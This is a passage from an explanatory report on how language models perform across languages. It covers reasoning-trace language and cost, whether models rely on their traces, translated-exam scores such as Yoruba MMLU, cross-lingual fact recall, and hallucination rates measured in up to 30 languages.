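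The cost of the traces changed more clearly. Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English in these models, so a Greek trace saves tokens only if it is much shorter in words:

| Model | Typical trace before training | Typical trace after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1,788 tokens | 586 tokens |
| NemotronH-30B | 681 tokens | 638 tokens |
| gpt-oss-20b | 396 tokens | 640 tokens |

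The training also made the models less flexible. An early version reasoned in Greek on all 1,000 questions even when told to use English. Before the further training, the released Qwen model had followed that instruction less than half the time. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) found a similar problem in models rewarded for reasoning in a single language. On questions in languages they had not been trained on, these models reasoned in the training language in 51% of traces and in the language of the question in only 35%.

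Training on many languages at once seems to help. Mofakhami and colleagues trained a 3.35B-parameter model on reasoning traces in 45 languages, with fewer than 5,000 translated examples in most of them, plus ordinary questions and answers in 67 languages. The model reasoned in the user's language more than 93% of the time across 60 languages, including some for which the training data contained no traces. English traces were still necessary for difficult mathematics.

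### Two ways to score Southeast Asian languages

*Native Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Low-Resource Southeast Asian Languages* (Lim, Tjhi and Chieu, 2026) scores every answer twice. The first score counts every correct answer, while the second counts a correct answer only if the model also reasoned in the language of the question. The training data consisted of 70,000 mathematics questions in English, Chinese, Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. For each question, the original model wrote a reasoning trace, another model translated it into the question's language where necessary, and the model in training learned to produce the translation followed by the original answer. A second training goal kept the model's internal state at the end of the translated trace close to its state at the end of the original one.

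For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the results on the 2025 AIME problems were:

| Average of seven languages | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, trace in any language | 68.6% | 60.9% |
| Correct, trace in the language of the question | 17.8% | 47.5% |
| Traces in the language of the question | 24.0% | 86.0% |

The untrained model failed almost completely in most of the seven languages, despite its average of 17.8%. In a smaller experiment, it averaged 41.6% by the stricter score in English, Chinese and Indonesian. Those three scores add up to about 125, and so do the scores for all seven languages (17.8 × 7), which leaves nothing for Filipino, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. If English and Chinese accounted for all 125 points and their scores stayed the same after training, the average for the other five languages must have risen to about 42%.

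Training lowered accuracy by 7.7 points when answers were scored regardless of the trace's language. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, lost no accuracy by that measure, but only 60% of its traces were in the right language after training. Lim and colleagues checked the language of each trace only between 70% and 90% of its length, to avoid counting text that the model had copied from the question. A trace that switched to English earlier and then switched back would have passed.

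Another approach is to combine two trained models. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* describes a 2026 experiment with French, German, Spanish, Swahili and Chinese. Copying some middle layers from a model that reasons in English into a model that reasons in one of these languages narrowed the reasoning gap between the two. The combined model still wrote its reasoning in the user's language.

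### How much models need the written trace

Reading a reasoning trace is a good way to check an answer only if the model used the trace to reach that answer. Models can also work out an answer internally before they write it down. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for this unwritten reasoning in 11 languages. They cut each trace at various points, from the start to the end, and made the model answer immediately.

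Their score gives credit for correct answers that had not yet appeared in the visible part of the trace. Suppose a model answers 60% of the problems correctly at one cut, and a quarter of those answers are already visible. It gets 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 for that cut. The final score is an average over all the cuts. On MGSM, the 32B R1-Distill model had these results:

| | English | Swahili | Telugu |
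|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy with cut traces | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Score for unwritten reasoning | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Second row ÷ first row | 71% | 79% | 77% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that unwritten reasoning is weaker in low-resource languages and that models depend more on the full trace in those languages. But the last row shows that when the model answered correctly from a cut trace, the answer was at least as likely to be missing from the visible part in Swahili and Telugu as in English. The lower scores therefore come from fewer correct answers, which misreading the questions alone could explain. On the AIME problems, the score was only 0.06 even in English, so the test could hardly detect a difference between languages.

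Some of the early answers came from memory. Liu and colleagues changed one number in problems that the model had solved without a reasoning trace. In ten attempts without a trace, the 32B model still produced the old answer to 32% of the changed problems in English and 37% in Swahili. About a tenth of the changes did not change the correct answer, so these figures somewhat overstate memorisation.

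In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) put mistakes into models' reasoning traces to test whether the models follow them. They tested four open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on exam questions in eight languages. In one test, they replaced a single word in the trace with its opposite and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer fell. On questions about medicine, religion and general facts, the probability fell by more than about 1% for 4% of answers in English and 35% of answers in Yoruba.

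Their explanation is that a model can ignore a mistake in its trace if it remembers the fact, but otherwise has to rely on what it has written. Mathematics and logic questions require reasoning in any language, so the mistake's effect should differ less between languages there, and it did. Among knowledge questions that a model had answered in both languages, the mistake changed only the Yoruba answer in 80 cases and only the English answer in 9. Among reasoning questions, the numbers were 73 and 40.

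This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding, because the two teams measured different things. Liu and colleagues' measure counts only correct answers, while Resck and colleagues' tracks whether the model keeps its answer, right or wrong. If a model misreads a Swahili problem and gives the same wrong answer with or without its trace, it shows no unwritten reasoning by Liu and colleagues' measure and no reliance on the trace by Resck and colleagues'.

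For a factual question, a trace in Yoruba may therefore be a better guide than one in English to why a small model gave its answer. The evidence for Yoruba is thin, since the models produced a usable trace and answer for only 35% of the questions in Yoruba, compared with 97% in English. The difference between knowledge and reasoning questions also shrank when Resck and colleagues excluded the models with the fewest usable answers in low-resource languages. Even a trace that influences the answer can leave out other influences. Resck and colleagues cite tests in several languages in which researchers added misleading hints to the questions, and the traces almost never mentioned the hints.

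## A general-knowledge exam translated into Yoruba

MMLU is the usual test of whether a model knows fewer facts in some languages than in others, which mathematics problems can't show. It is an American multiple-choice exam that several organisations have translated.

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for developers who use its Claude models, lists each model's scores on translations of MMLU as percentages of its English score. A model that got 80% in English and 60% in Yoruba would have a listed Yoruba score of 75%. Every model scores lowest in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak, mainly in south-western Nigeria. In October 2025 the highest Yoruba score was 78.9% and the lowest was 46.1%. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 98.5%, and even the small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 87.0%.

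| Language | Opus 4 (2025 table) | Haiku 3.5 (2025 table) | Fable 5.2 (2026 table) | Haiku 5.5 (2026 table) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.0% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| Hindi | 96.7% | 80.1% | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | 95.2% | 72.9% | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| Swahili | 89.5% | 64.7% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 78.9% | 46.1% | 98.5% | 87.0% |

### How much of the rise is real

The two tables come from different tests. For the older table, Anthropic used a version of MMLU that professional translators had produced in 14 languages. The newer one uses Global-MMLU, a 42-language version from the research group Cohere Labs. In the newer test, the models also reasoned at their highest effort setting, and Anthropic left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that a model didn't answer.

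The exclusions make little difference because they remove at most 1.7% of the questions from any score. Even if Fable 5.2 had answered every excluded Yoruba question wrong and had no exclusions in English, its relative score would still be 96.8% (98.5 × 0.983).

The change of test probably explains little of the rise either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a technical report from February, includes Global-MMLU results for the older Sonnet 4.5. That model scored 73.2% in Yoruba and 93.1% in English, a relative score of 78.6%, which is almost the same as Opus 4's on the older test. Sonnet 4.6 then reached 86.4% on Global-MMLU, and Sonnet 5.5 reached 93.6%.

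Sonnet 4.6 may have scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 partly because it reasoned more. Anthropic limited Sonnet 4.5 to 1,024 tokens of reasoning per question but ran Sonnet 4.6 at maximum effort. That setting raised Sonnet 4.6's Global-MMLU score by about 7 points compared with no reasoning. Sonnet 5.5 also ran at maximum effort, so the effort setting can't explain its further gain.

### Gemini and GPT on the same exam

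For the February system card, Anthropic also ran Global-MMLU on Google's and OpenAI's best models of the time:

| Model | English | Yoruba | Yoruba relative to English | Wrong answers in Yoruba for each one in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.4% | 86.2% | 91.3% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 93.1% | 82.4% | 88.5% | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.9% | 81.3% | 86.6% | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.9% | 80.3% | 86.4% | 2.8 |

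These models had almost the same English scores, but Gemini was about 5 points ahead of the Claude models in Yoruba. Some of that lead may come from longer reasoning. On a sample of English questions, Gemini typically used 1,078 reasoning tokens, compared with 246 for Sonnet 4.6 and 127 for GPT-5.2 Pro. Gemini was set to high reasoning effort, GPT to medium and Claude to maximum. All four models are older than Fable 5.2, so its 98.5% doesn't show that Claude is now ahead of Google's and OpenAI's current models.

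Gemini and GPT scored lowest in Yoruba among the 12 languages that the system card classes as low-resource. Sonnet 4.6 scored lower in Igbo, another large Nigerian language (76.7%), and Chichewa, the main language of Malawi (78.8%), than in Yoruba. Neither language is in the table that Anthropic publishes for developers.

Amharic did better than Yoruba in every model, even though it takes far more tokens. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 87.9% in Amharic and 82.4% in Yoruba. Differences in translation quality may have affected this comparison, but a high token premium doesn't prevent a strong model from doing well on a multiple-choice exam.

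### What 98.5% can hide

When a model's English score is high, its relative score makes the remaining gap in Yoruba look small. If Fable 5.2 scored 94% in English, it would score 92.6% in Yoruba, and its share of wrong answers would rise from 6.0% to 7.4%. That difference is small, but it means almost a quarter more mistakes. If Haiku 5.5 scored 90% in English, it would score 78.3% in Yoruba, and its share of wrong answers would more than double, from 10% to 21.7%.

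Guessing also raises the lower scores. Each MMLU question has four possible answers, so a model that knows a share *k* of them and guesses the rest at random will score:

score = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4

Solving for *k* gives (score − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, with both as fractions of 1. For Sonnet 4.6, *k* is 90.5% in English and 73.7% in Yoruba, so correcting for guessing lowers its relative score from 86.4% to 81.4%. The correction is larger for weak models. If Haiku 3.5 had scored 75% in English, its relative score of 46.1% would give a Yoruba score of 34.6%, and *k* would be 67% in English but only 13% in Yoruba.

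Real models can also do better than random guessing without understanding the whole question. One question in *MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of translated tests in 61 languages, is which piece of safety equipment keeps mould spores out of the respiratory system. The choices are safety goggles, a breathing mask, rubber gloves and a lead apron. A model that understood only "respiratory" and "breathing mask" could get it right. To explain to a Yoruba-speaking builder how to protect himself from mould, the model would have to produce the facts itself and write them in good Yoruba.

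The exam is also American and covers subjects such as US history. English text about these subjects is plentiful, so a model may be able to answer by understanding the Yoruba question and recalling the answer from English. This ability is useful, but it is weak evidence that the model knows Yoruba history, Nigerian law or the crops that grow around Ibadan.

A score in Yoruba doesn't show how well a model performs in most other languages. Global-MMLU includes nine African languages besides Arabic, out of more than 2,000 spoken on the continent. It leaves out many of the languages with the largest gaps in mathematics or the highest token counts, including Odia, Chuvash, Burmese, Khmer, Santali and Shan.

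### Indian exams and other local questions

MILU, a test from the Indian research centre AI4Bharat, covers ten Indian languages and English and includes questions that depend on Indian culture. The gaps in Anthropic's February results are smaller than on Global-MMLU:

| Language | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Hindi | 96.3% | 92.8% | 92.4% |
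| Odia | 91.8% | 87.9% | 87.8% |
| Punjabi | 91.3% | 87.2% | 87.3% |
| Malayalam | 91.3% | 87.0% | 86.6% |

GPT-5.2 Pro kept 96% of its English score in Odia on MILU, while the newer GPT-5.4 kept only 77% on PluraMath. The tests differ enough to account for this gap. PluraMath required worked answers to hard problems under a tight token limit, whereas MILU mostly involves choosing the right fact.

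All three models did slightly better in Hindi than in English, probably because the Hindi questions are a little easier. If the questions differ in difficulty between languages, the gap of 3 to 4 points for Odia isn't an exact measure of the models' weakness in Odia.

INCLUDE uses questions from local exams in 44 languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, has a section on INCLUDE, Global-MMLU and MILU. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, covers only Global-MMLU and MILU. Locally written exams don't have matching questions across languages, so they don't fit a table of scores relative to English, but they would be more useful to someone deciding whether to use Claude in a Nigerian school.

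### MuBench and AfroBench

MuBench uses the same questions in every language, so gaps between languages are easier to interpret. GPT-4o translated 12 English test collections, and Han and colleagues removed questions whose answers might vary between cultures. The 61 languages include Icelandic and Irish but not Yoruba, Hausa or Amharic, although Han and colleagues describe the 61 as those with the most native speakers. The only languages from sub-Saharan Africa are Swahili and Afrikaans.

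The strongest model they tested was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Its average across languages was below its English score on all eight tests in the main results, but by very different amounts:

| Test | What the model has to do | Average gap to English |
|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | Choose the right ending for a short story | 1.6 points |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions | 2.3 points |
| BMLAMA | Recall a fact, such as where a king was born | 6.9 points |
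| WinoGrande | Work out which person or thing a sentence refers to | 10.4 points |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation | 10.8 points |
| MultiNLI | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 11.2 points |

On MMLU, this 2024 model's average across languages was 97% of its English score, while the gap on MultiNLI was five times as large. So a model can come close to its English score on a translated MMLU and still be much weaker at ordinary language understanding. The true gaps may be larger, because GPT-4o translated the tests itself and machine-translated tests can look easier than human-translated ones. However, human reviewers rated MuBench's MMLU translations about as highly as professional ones in nine well-resourced languages.

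A gap can also be small because a model does badly in every language, as the smaller open-weight models in MuBench did. Gemma 3 12B averaged 26.3% on MMLU, which was barely better than guessing and only 0.9 points below its English score. Models that were well above guessing but still far from a perfect score in English often had wide gaps. On BMLAMA, Qwen2.5-72B averaged 20 points below its English score. Han and colleagues found that larger models didn't consistently have smaller gaps, and that gaps only began to close once a model was close to the top score in English. All the models in Anthropic's February table scored between 92.9% and 94.4% in English, so they may have reached that point on Global-MMLU, and a harder exam could reopen the gap.

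AfroBench was built for African languages and tests more than knowledge. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* by Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), most of whom belong to Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African language technology, includes results from a shorter version with seven tasks in 14 languages, one of which is Yoruba. The newest models are from the first half of 2025:

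| Task | GPT-4.1, English | GPT-4.1, African average | Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | Gemini 2.0 Flash, African average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a text's topic | 89.7 | 84.8 | 86.8 | 84.9 |
| MMLU | 71.4 | 60.2 | 80.8 | 57.8 |
| Mathematics | 82.4 | 59.9 | 92.8 | 67.5 |
| Judging whether a sentence follows | 88.5 | 67.5 | 87.0 | 66.5 |
| Translating into the language | 73.1 | 47.3 | 73.1 | 49.6 |

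These models recognised a text's topic in African languages nearly as well as in English, but they had far more trouble with mathematics and with judging what follows from a sentence. GPT-4.1's largest gap is in translation, the only one of these tasks that requires good writing. Translation scores measure overlap with a human translation, so they are less comparable between languages than the percentages for the other tasks.

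The scoring also seems to have missed correct answers. Llama 4 got 11.2% on MMLU in English, well below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because it didn't answer in the required format. GPT-4.1's 71.4% looks low too. Such errors could make the measured gaps too small or too large. The results suggest which tasks were hardest in 2025, but Fable 5.2 would presumably do much better.

### How a model can know a fact in only one language

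On a translated exam, a model sometimes fails a question that it can answer in English. This can happen because a model picks up facts by learning to predict text, which links the words of a question in a particular language to the words of an answer. A model that has read many German articles about film may learn that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt. To answer the same question in Hindi, it has to turn the Hindi words into internal activity similar enough to what the German words produce to bring up Meister's name, and then write the name in Hindi script. If the first step fails, the model may name another actor.

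Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) designed *ECLeKTic* to test for this kind of failure. To find facts that a model had probably read in only one language, they looked for Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. They sampled 100 articles per language, each with at least 100 views in 2023, and used Google's Gemini to write a question and answer from the opening sentences of each article.

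Human annotators then removed questions about science and other general knowledge. They added any context a foreign reader would need. For example, a Hebrew question about the television programme *Survivor* had to specify the Israeli version. The remaining 384 questions were machine-translated into all 12 languages, making 4,608 in total, and other annotators checked the translations. The models had to answer from memory, and Gemini 2.0 Flash marked their answers using the original article.

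Goldman and colleagues report two scores. One is the share of questions that a model answers correctly both in the original language and in the language of the test. The other is a transfer score, which counts only questions that the model gets right in the original language and gives the share it also gets right in the other. Dividing the first score by the second gives the share that the model knew in the original language:

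| Model | Right in both languages | Transfer score | Right in the original language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8% | 23.5% | 12% |

Out of every 100 questions, Gemini 2.0 Pro got about 36 wrong even in the original language, 22 right in that language but wrong in the other, and 42 right in both. Missing knowledge therefore caused more errors than failed transfer, but the model still failed to transfer about a third of the answers it got right in the original language.

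Larger models improved mostly because they had more knowledge. In the Qwen 2.5 series, the transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but a further fivefold increase in size added only about 7 points. The share of questions that a model answered correctly in both languages kept rising.

Goldman and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help:

| Help in the prompt | Transfer score |
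|---|---|
| None | 62.3% |
| A general hint to use knowledge from another language | 64.4% |
| The name of the original language | 70.0% |
| The title of the original article | 75.8% |
| The article itself | 96.0% |

When given the article, the model could almost always answer in the other language. It evidently understood the questions and could express the answers, so most of the failures came from failing to recall the fact. Naming the original language added nearly 8 points without giving the model information about the subject. The improvement from adding the title is weaker evidence because the title can give away the answer, as in the Brad Pitt example, where the article is about Tobias Meister.

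### Shared alphabets

Facts transferred most easily between languages with the same script. Every fact that Gemini 2.0 Pro recalled in German, it also recalled in Indonesian, which is unrelated to German but uses the Latin alphabet. From Portuguese to Japanese, the transfer score was only 23.5%. This is probably because names keep their spelling within a script, so "Brad Pitt" produces the same tokens in German and Indonesian but different ones in Japanese. The scores for individual language pairs are rough, since the German part of the test, for example, had only 16 questions.

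Facts also transferred better from Hindi than into it. Facts from Hindi sources had an average transfer score of 78.6%, while facts from other languages transferred to Hindi only 59.6% of the time. Someone asking in English about an Indian subject would therefore benefit more from the model's Hindi knowledge than someone asking in Hindi would from its knowledge in other languages.

Yoruba was not in the test. On Global-MMLU, the strong models did better in Amharic than in Yoruba, although Yoruba's Latin alphabet should make it easier than Amharic's script does to retrieve facts from English. Script is only one influence, and Han and colleagues found that models' answers agree most between languages of the same family. Yoruba and Swahili both belong to the large Niger-Congo family, but few of its languages have much text online.

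The results depend on how well Wikipedia represents a model's training data. If the German fact also appeared on English news sites, a model that answered in English might have learned it there, and the test would overstate transfer. The eight models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may transfer knowledge better. Fable 5.2's results on Global-MMLU are consistent with better transfer but aren't direct evidence of it, since the model's training data may have included some of the same facts in Yoruba.

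### Searching memory in another language

If a fact is easier to find in another language, a model may be able to recover it by reasoning in that language. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, tested this with six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. They used ECLeKTic and CLIKE, a test of facts from Wikidata, a public database. Together, the tests cover 17 languages. In one condition, the model considered where the fact came from, chose a language to reason in, and translated its answer back.

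On ECLeKTic, reasoning in the language of the question raised accuracy by 6 points compared with answering directly. Reasoning in English raised it by 9 points, and letting the model choose the language raised it by 15, so the extra reasoning alone explains less than half of the largest improvement. Models that chose the language themselves scored 53.1%, slightly higher than the 51.0% they scored when prompted to use the true original language.

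CLIKE is closer to an ordinary exam, because the subjects of its questions have Wikipedia articles in every language in the test. The results by language show how often a model failed to find even these facts:

| Language of the question | Direct answer | Reasoning in the same language | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in a language the model chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.5% | 72.6% | 66.5% | 75.5% |
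| Bengali | 44.4% | 44.8% | 61.2% | 64.5% |
| Arabic | 43.3% | 52.1% | 58.8% | 67.0% |
| Japanese | 39.3% | 52.6% | 67.2% | 66.8% |

Reasoning in Bengali hardly helped with Bengali questions, but reasoning in English added 17 points. The questions differed between languages, so comparisons along a row are more reliable than those down a column.

Switching language also worked better than trying more often. On CLIKE, a single attempt in a language that the model chose gave an average accuracy of 70.4%, compared with 61.2% for a majority vote over thirteen attempts in the language of the question. For Bengali or Yoruba users, who already pay for extra tokens, one attempt in a well-chosen language is a much cheaper way to get a better answer.

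Thirteen attempts in chosen languages did better still, but voting lost much of the gain. When Diskind and colleagues had models try every language in the ECLeKTic test, accuracy rose by 44 points if a question counted as correct whenever at least one attempt was right, but by only about 21 points with the best method of picking a single answer. Some of the 44 points may come from lucky guesses, but a correct answer that a model can find in only one language also tends to be outvoted by wrong answers from the others.

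This may explain why reasoning helped Claude on Global-MMLU. A model that understands a Yoruba question well enough can restate it in English and recall the answer in English. That works for an American exam because the facts are in English text. English was a less useful language to reason in on ECLeKTic, where many of the facts come from other languages. If the only detailed accounts of a local festival are in Yoruba, a model that reasons in English may not recall them. If developers never included those accounts in the training text, reasoning in a different language won't help.

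### Giving the model a document

A system with web search can get around the problem by putting the fact into the prompt. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. Only the non-English article contained the answer. They chose facts more recent than each model's training data, so that the models had to use the articles.

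Five large models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored about the same whether the question was in English or in the language of the article containing the answer. Three open-weight models with 8 billion parameters scored 12 to 18 points lower when the question was in English. Aya Expanse, a model trained specifically for many languages, had the largest gap.

When the articles contradicted each other, however, the models tended strongly to follow the one in the language of the question. Ki and colleagues tested this by having a model insert a different date, name or number into the English article, then asking the same question in both languages. A Bengali speaker and an English speaker could therefore get different answers from the same two documents. Further training reduced the preference for the article in the question's language by up to 61.5%.

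## Hallucination rates measured in 30 languages

A hallucination is a statement by a model that is false or not supported by the source it should rely on. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) estimated what share of the tokens written by 11 small open-weight models was hallucinated in each of 30 languages. This share had no correlation with a language's digital footprint, even though models know fewer facts in many low-resource languages. The paper measured digital footprint by a language's share of Common Crawl and its number of Wikipedia articles. The lowest hallucination rate was 5.8% in Sindhi, a language of Pakistan and India with only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles. The highest was 16.8% in Hebrew, which has far more text online.

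Other studies have found higher rates in low-resource languages. The disagreement comes partly from what each study counts and partly from how well its software can spot a false statement in each language.

### A detector trained on planted errors

ul Islam and colleagues drew articles at random from each language's Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write about two questions on each, 51,133 in all. The models, which came from six families and had at most 9 billion parameters, wrote free-form answers. Checking these by hand in 30 languages would have cost too much, so the team trained a detector. It reads an answer together with the opening summary of the Wikipedia article and labels each token as hallucinated or not.

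The training data began as about 30,000 English passages into which a language model had inserted deliberate errors, such as a wrong name or an invented event. Meta's translation model NLLB translated the passages into the 30 languages, and ul Islam and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 8B on all the translations together.

To test the detector, they had GPT-4 write answers to 300 questions in each language and then plant errors in them. GPT-4's own record of the errors served as the answer key. For Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, human annotators also marked the errors. Precision is the share of the tokens flagged by the detector that really are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that it flags:

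| Language | Answer key | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Human | 58% | 74% |
| German | GPT-4 | 92% | 88% |
| Arabic | Human | 74% | 53% |
| Arabic | GPT-4 | 93% | 75% |
| Sindhi | GPT-4 | 82% | 69% |
| Hebrew | GPT-4 | 83% | 33% |

The detector did much worse against the human labels. Ul Islam and colleagues argue that this matters little, because their final estimate depends on the ratio of precision to recall, not on how high either is. For three models in the five languages, estimates based on GPT-4's labels and on the human labels had a correlation of 0.83. Some results still differed, such as Llama 3's rate in German, which was 11.5% with GPT-4's labels and 8.7% with the human ones. All five languages also have plenty of text, so the comparison provides little evidence about Sindhi or Urdu.

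The team had planned to include Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil but dropped them because even GPT-4 and Gemini wrote them badly. The lack of correlation was therefore found only in languages that GPT-4 could write reasonably well, which excludes some languages where hallucination is most likely.

The questions also differed between languages because they came from different articles. If the longer articles in a small Wikipedia are mostly about famous subjects, the Sindhi questions may have been easier than the Hebrew ones.

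### Where the Hebrew figure comes from

ul Islam and colleagues corrected the detector's count for its known errors:

estimated rate = (precision × flagged tokens) ÷ (recall × all tokens)

Suppose the detector flags 600 of 10,000 tokens, with a precision of 80% and a recall of 60%. Then 480 of the 600 flagged tokens are hallucinated. These are 60% of all the hallucinated tokens, so the total is 800, a rate of 8%.

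In Hebrew, the correction multiplies the flagged share by about 2.5 (83 ÷ 33), compared with 1.2 in Sindhi. Undoing the correction shows that the detector flagged roughly 6.7% of the Hebrew tokens and 4.9% of the Sindhi ones, so the correction widened the gap from about 2 points to 11. The wider gap could be right if the detector misses two-thirds of Hebrew errors, but that recall figure comes from errors that GPT-4 planted. If the detector caught 60% of the errors that models make on their own, the Hebrew rate would be about 9%.

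Precision has a further problem, because it depends on how common errors are. GPT-4 planted nearly five errors in each short test answer, far more than the models' own answers probably contained. Suppose a detector catches 75% of hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones:

| | Test answers | Ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated tokens per 100 | 40 | 5 |
| Rightly flagged | 30 | 3.75 |
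| Wrongly flagged | 3 | 4.75 |
| Precision | 91% | 44% |

Using the test precision on the ordinary answers gives an estimate of 10.3% (0.91 × 8.5 ÷ 0.75), about twice the true rate of 5%. The error would differ between languages if the detector raised more false alarms in some than in others. Comparing the two answer keys could not have revealed this, because both covered the same answers, which were full of planted errors. Each language's rate is so uncertain that a real link between hallucination rate and the amount of text could easily have gone unnoticed.

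ul Islam and colleagues also report that models which support more languages hallucinate more. This rests on only a handful of model families and barely reaches statistical significance.

### Three ways to count

The models wrote longer answers in languages they knew better. High-resource languages therefore had more hallucinated tokens in total, though not a higher share of them. Here is an invented example in which a model answers 100 questions in each of two languages:

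| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 20 | 5 |
| Tokens per claim | 10 | 15 |
| Share of claims that are false | 5% | 10% |
| False tokens in total | 1,000 | 750 |
| False tokens per token written | 5% | 10% |
| Answers with at least one falsehood | 64% | 41% |

English looks worse by the first and third measures, while Swahili looks worse by the second. The third measure depends on answer length because each extra claim could be false. If a share *q* of claims is false and the errors are independent, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one false claim with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For English, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

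Something similar happened with real models in *Multilingual hallucination gaps* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024). Six open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters wrote biographies of the same 485 people in 19 languages. GPT-4 translated them into English, and another model split each one into short facts and checked them against English Wikipedia. The low-resource group consisted of Bengali, Malay, Tamil, Swahili and Javanese:

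| | English | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts per biography | 82 | 34 |
| Share supported by Wikipedia | 71.8% | 47.6% |
| Supported facts | 59 | 16 |
| Unsupported facts | 23 | 18 |

The last two rows are approximate because they are products of averages. The English biographies contained slightly more unsupported facts, but also almost four times as many supported ones. When the models were asked in English to write in the other language, the share of supported facts in the low-resource group rose to 56.9%.

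The comparison is fairer than one based on different articles because it covers the same people in every language. However, the scoring method can penalise biographies with fewer than ten facts, so brevity may explain part of the low score. Even when English Wikipedia's text was checked against English Wikipedia itself, the checker typically marked only 90% to 100% of it as supported. Most of the models did not officially support most of the five languages, and they rarely managed to write in Malay or Javanese at all.

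The pattern was less regular in stronger models of the time. *Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on writing biographies of national leaders in nine languages. English Wikipedia supported 61.9% of the facts in Swahili, 61.5% in English and 58.2% in Bengali, but only 48.7% in Chinese and Korean, which have far more text than Swahili or Bengali. The older GPT-3.5 scored 12% in Bengali.

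In all eight models that Shafayat and colleagues tested, Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet, scored higher than Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Bengali, which don't. A shared alphabet may help a model recall names and dates it learned from English text, as in Goldman and colleagues' test of facts from Wikipedia. Vague writing could also have raised Swahili's scores, because the method gives "attended a renowned university" as much credit as the name of the university.

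### Icelandic answers based on a supplied article

*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) tests for hallucinations that contradict a text given to the model. Its benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, uses the questions from an existing dataset, MultiWikiQA. The model receives a Wikipedia article and a question whose answer appears word for word in the article, so it doesn't need to have learned the fact in training.

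To train their detectors, they had GPT-5-mini turn correct answers into false but plausible ones and mark what it had changed. They then trained a small language model on 4,000 correct and 4,000 false answers per language. They released detectors for 30 European languages but measured hallucination rates in only four. The table gives the share of answers in which the detector flagged at least one token:

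| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito 32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito 70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

Every model did worst in Icelandic, even though the language has a fairly large web presence for its number of speakers. The order of the two Cogito models in Icelandic reverses when measured by share of tokens, with 18% for the smaller model and 15% for the larger.

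Unlike ul Islam and colleagues, Thoresen and Smart did not correct these rates for the detector's mistakes. They report that it classified about 90% of tokens correctly in both Danish and German, but they give no accuracy for Icelandic. They also warn that it may raise more false alarms in lower-resource languages. If it wrongly flagged 15% of correct Icelandic answers, false alarms would account for most of the Cogito models' rate. False alarms are less likely to explain the 60% rate, because the same detector flagged only 18% of the best model's answers.

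Thoresen and Smart suspect that splitting words into more tokens also inflates the share of tokens flagged. This would happen only if false words split into more tokens than true ones, since otherwise the false tokens and the total rise in proportion. But splitting words into more tokens does make a whole answer more likely to be flagged. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of tokens, independently of each other, it flags at least one token in about 10% of correct answers that are 10 tokens long and 18% of those that are 20 tokens long. A language that needs twice as many tokens would then seem to have nearly twice as many faulty answers, even if the model never made a mistake.

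### Low rates in Swahili and Yoruba

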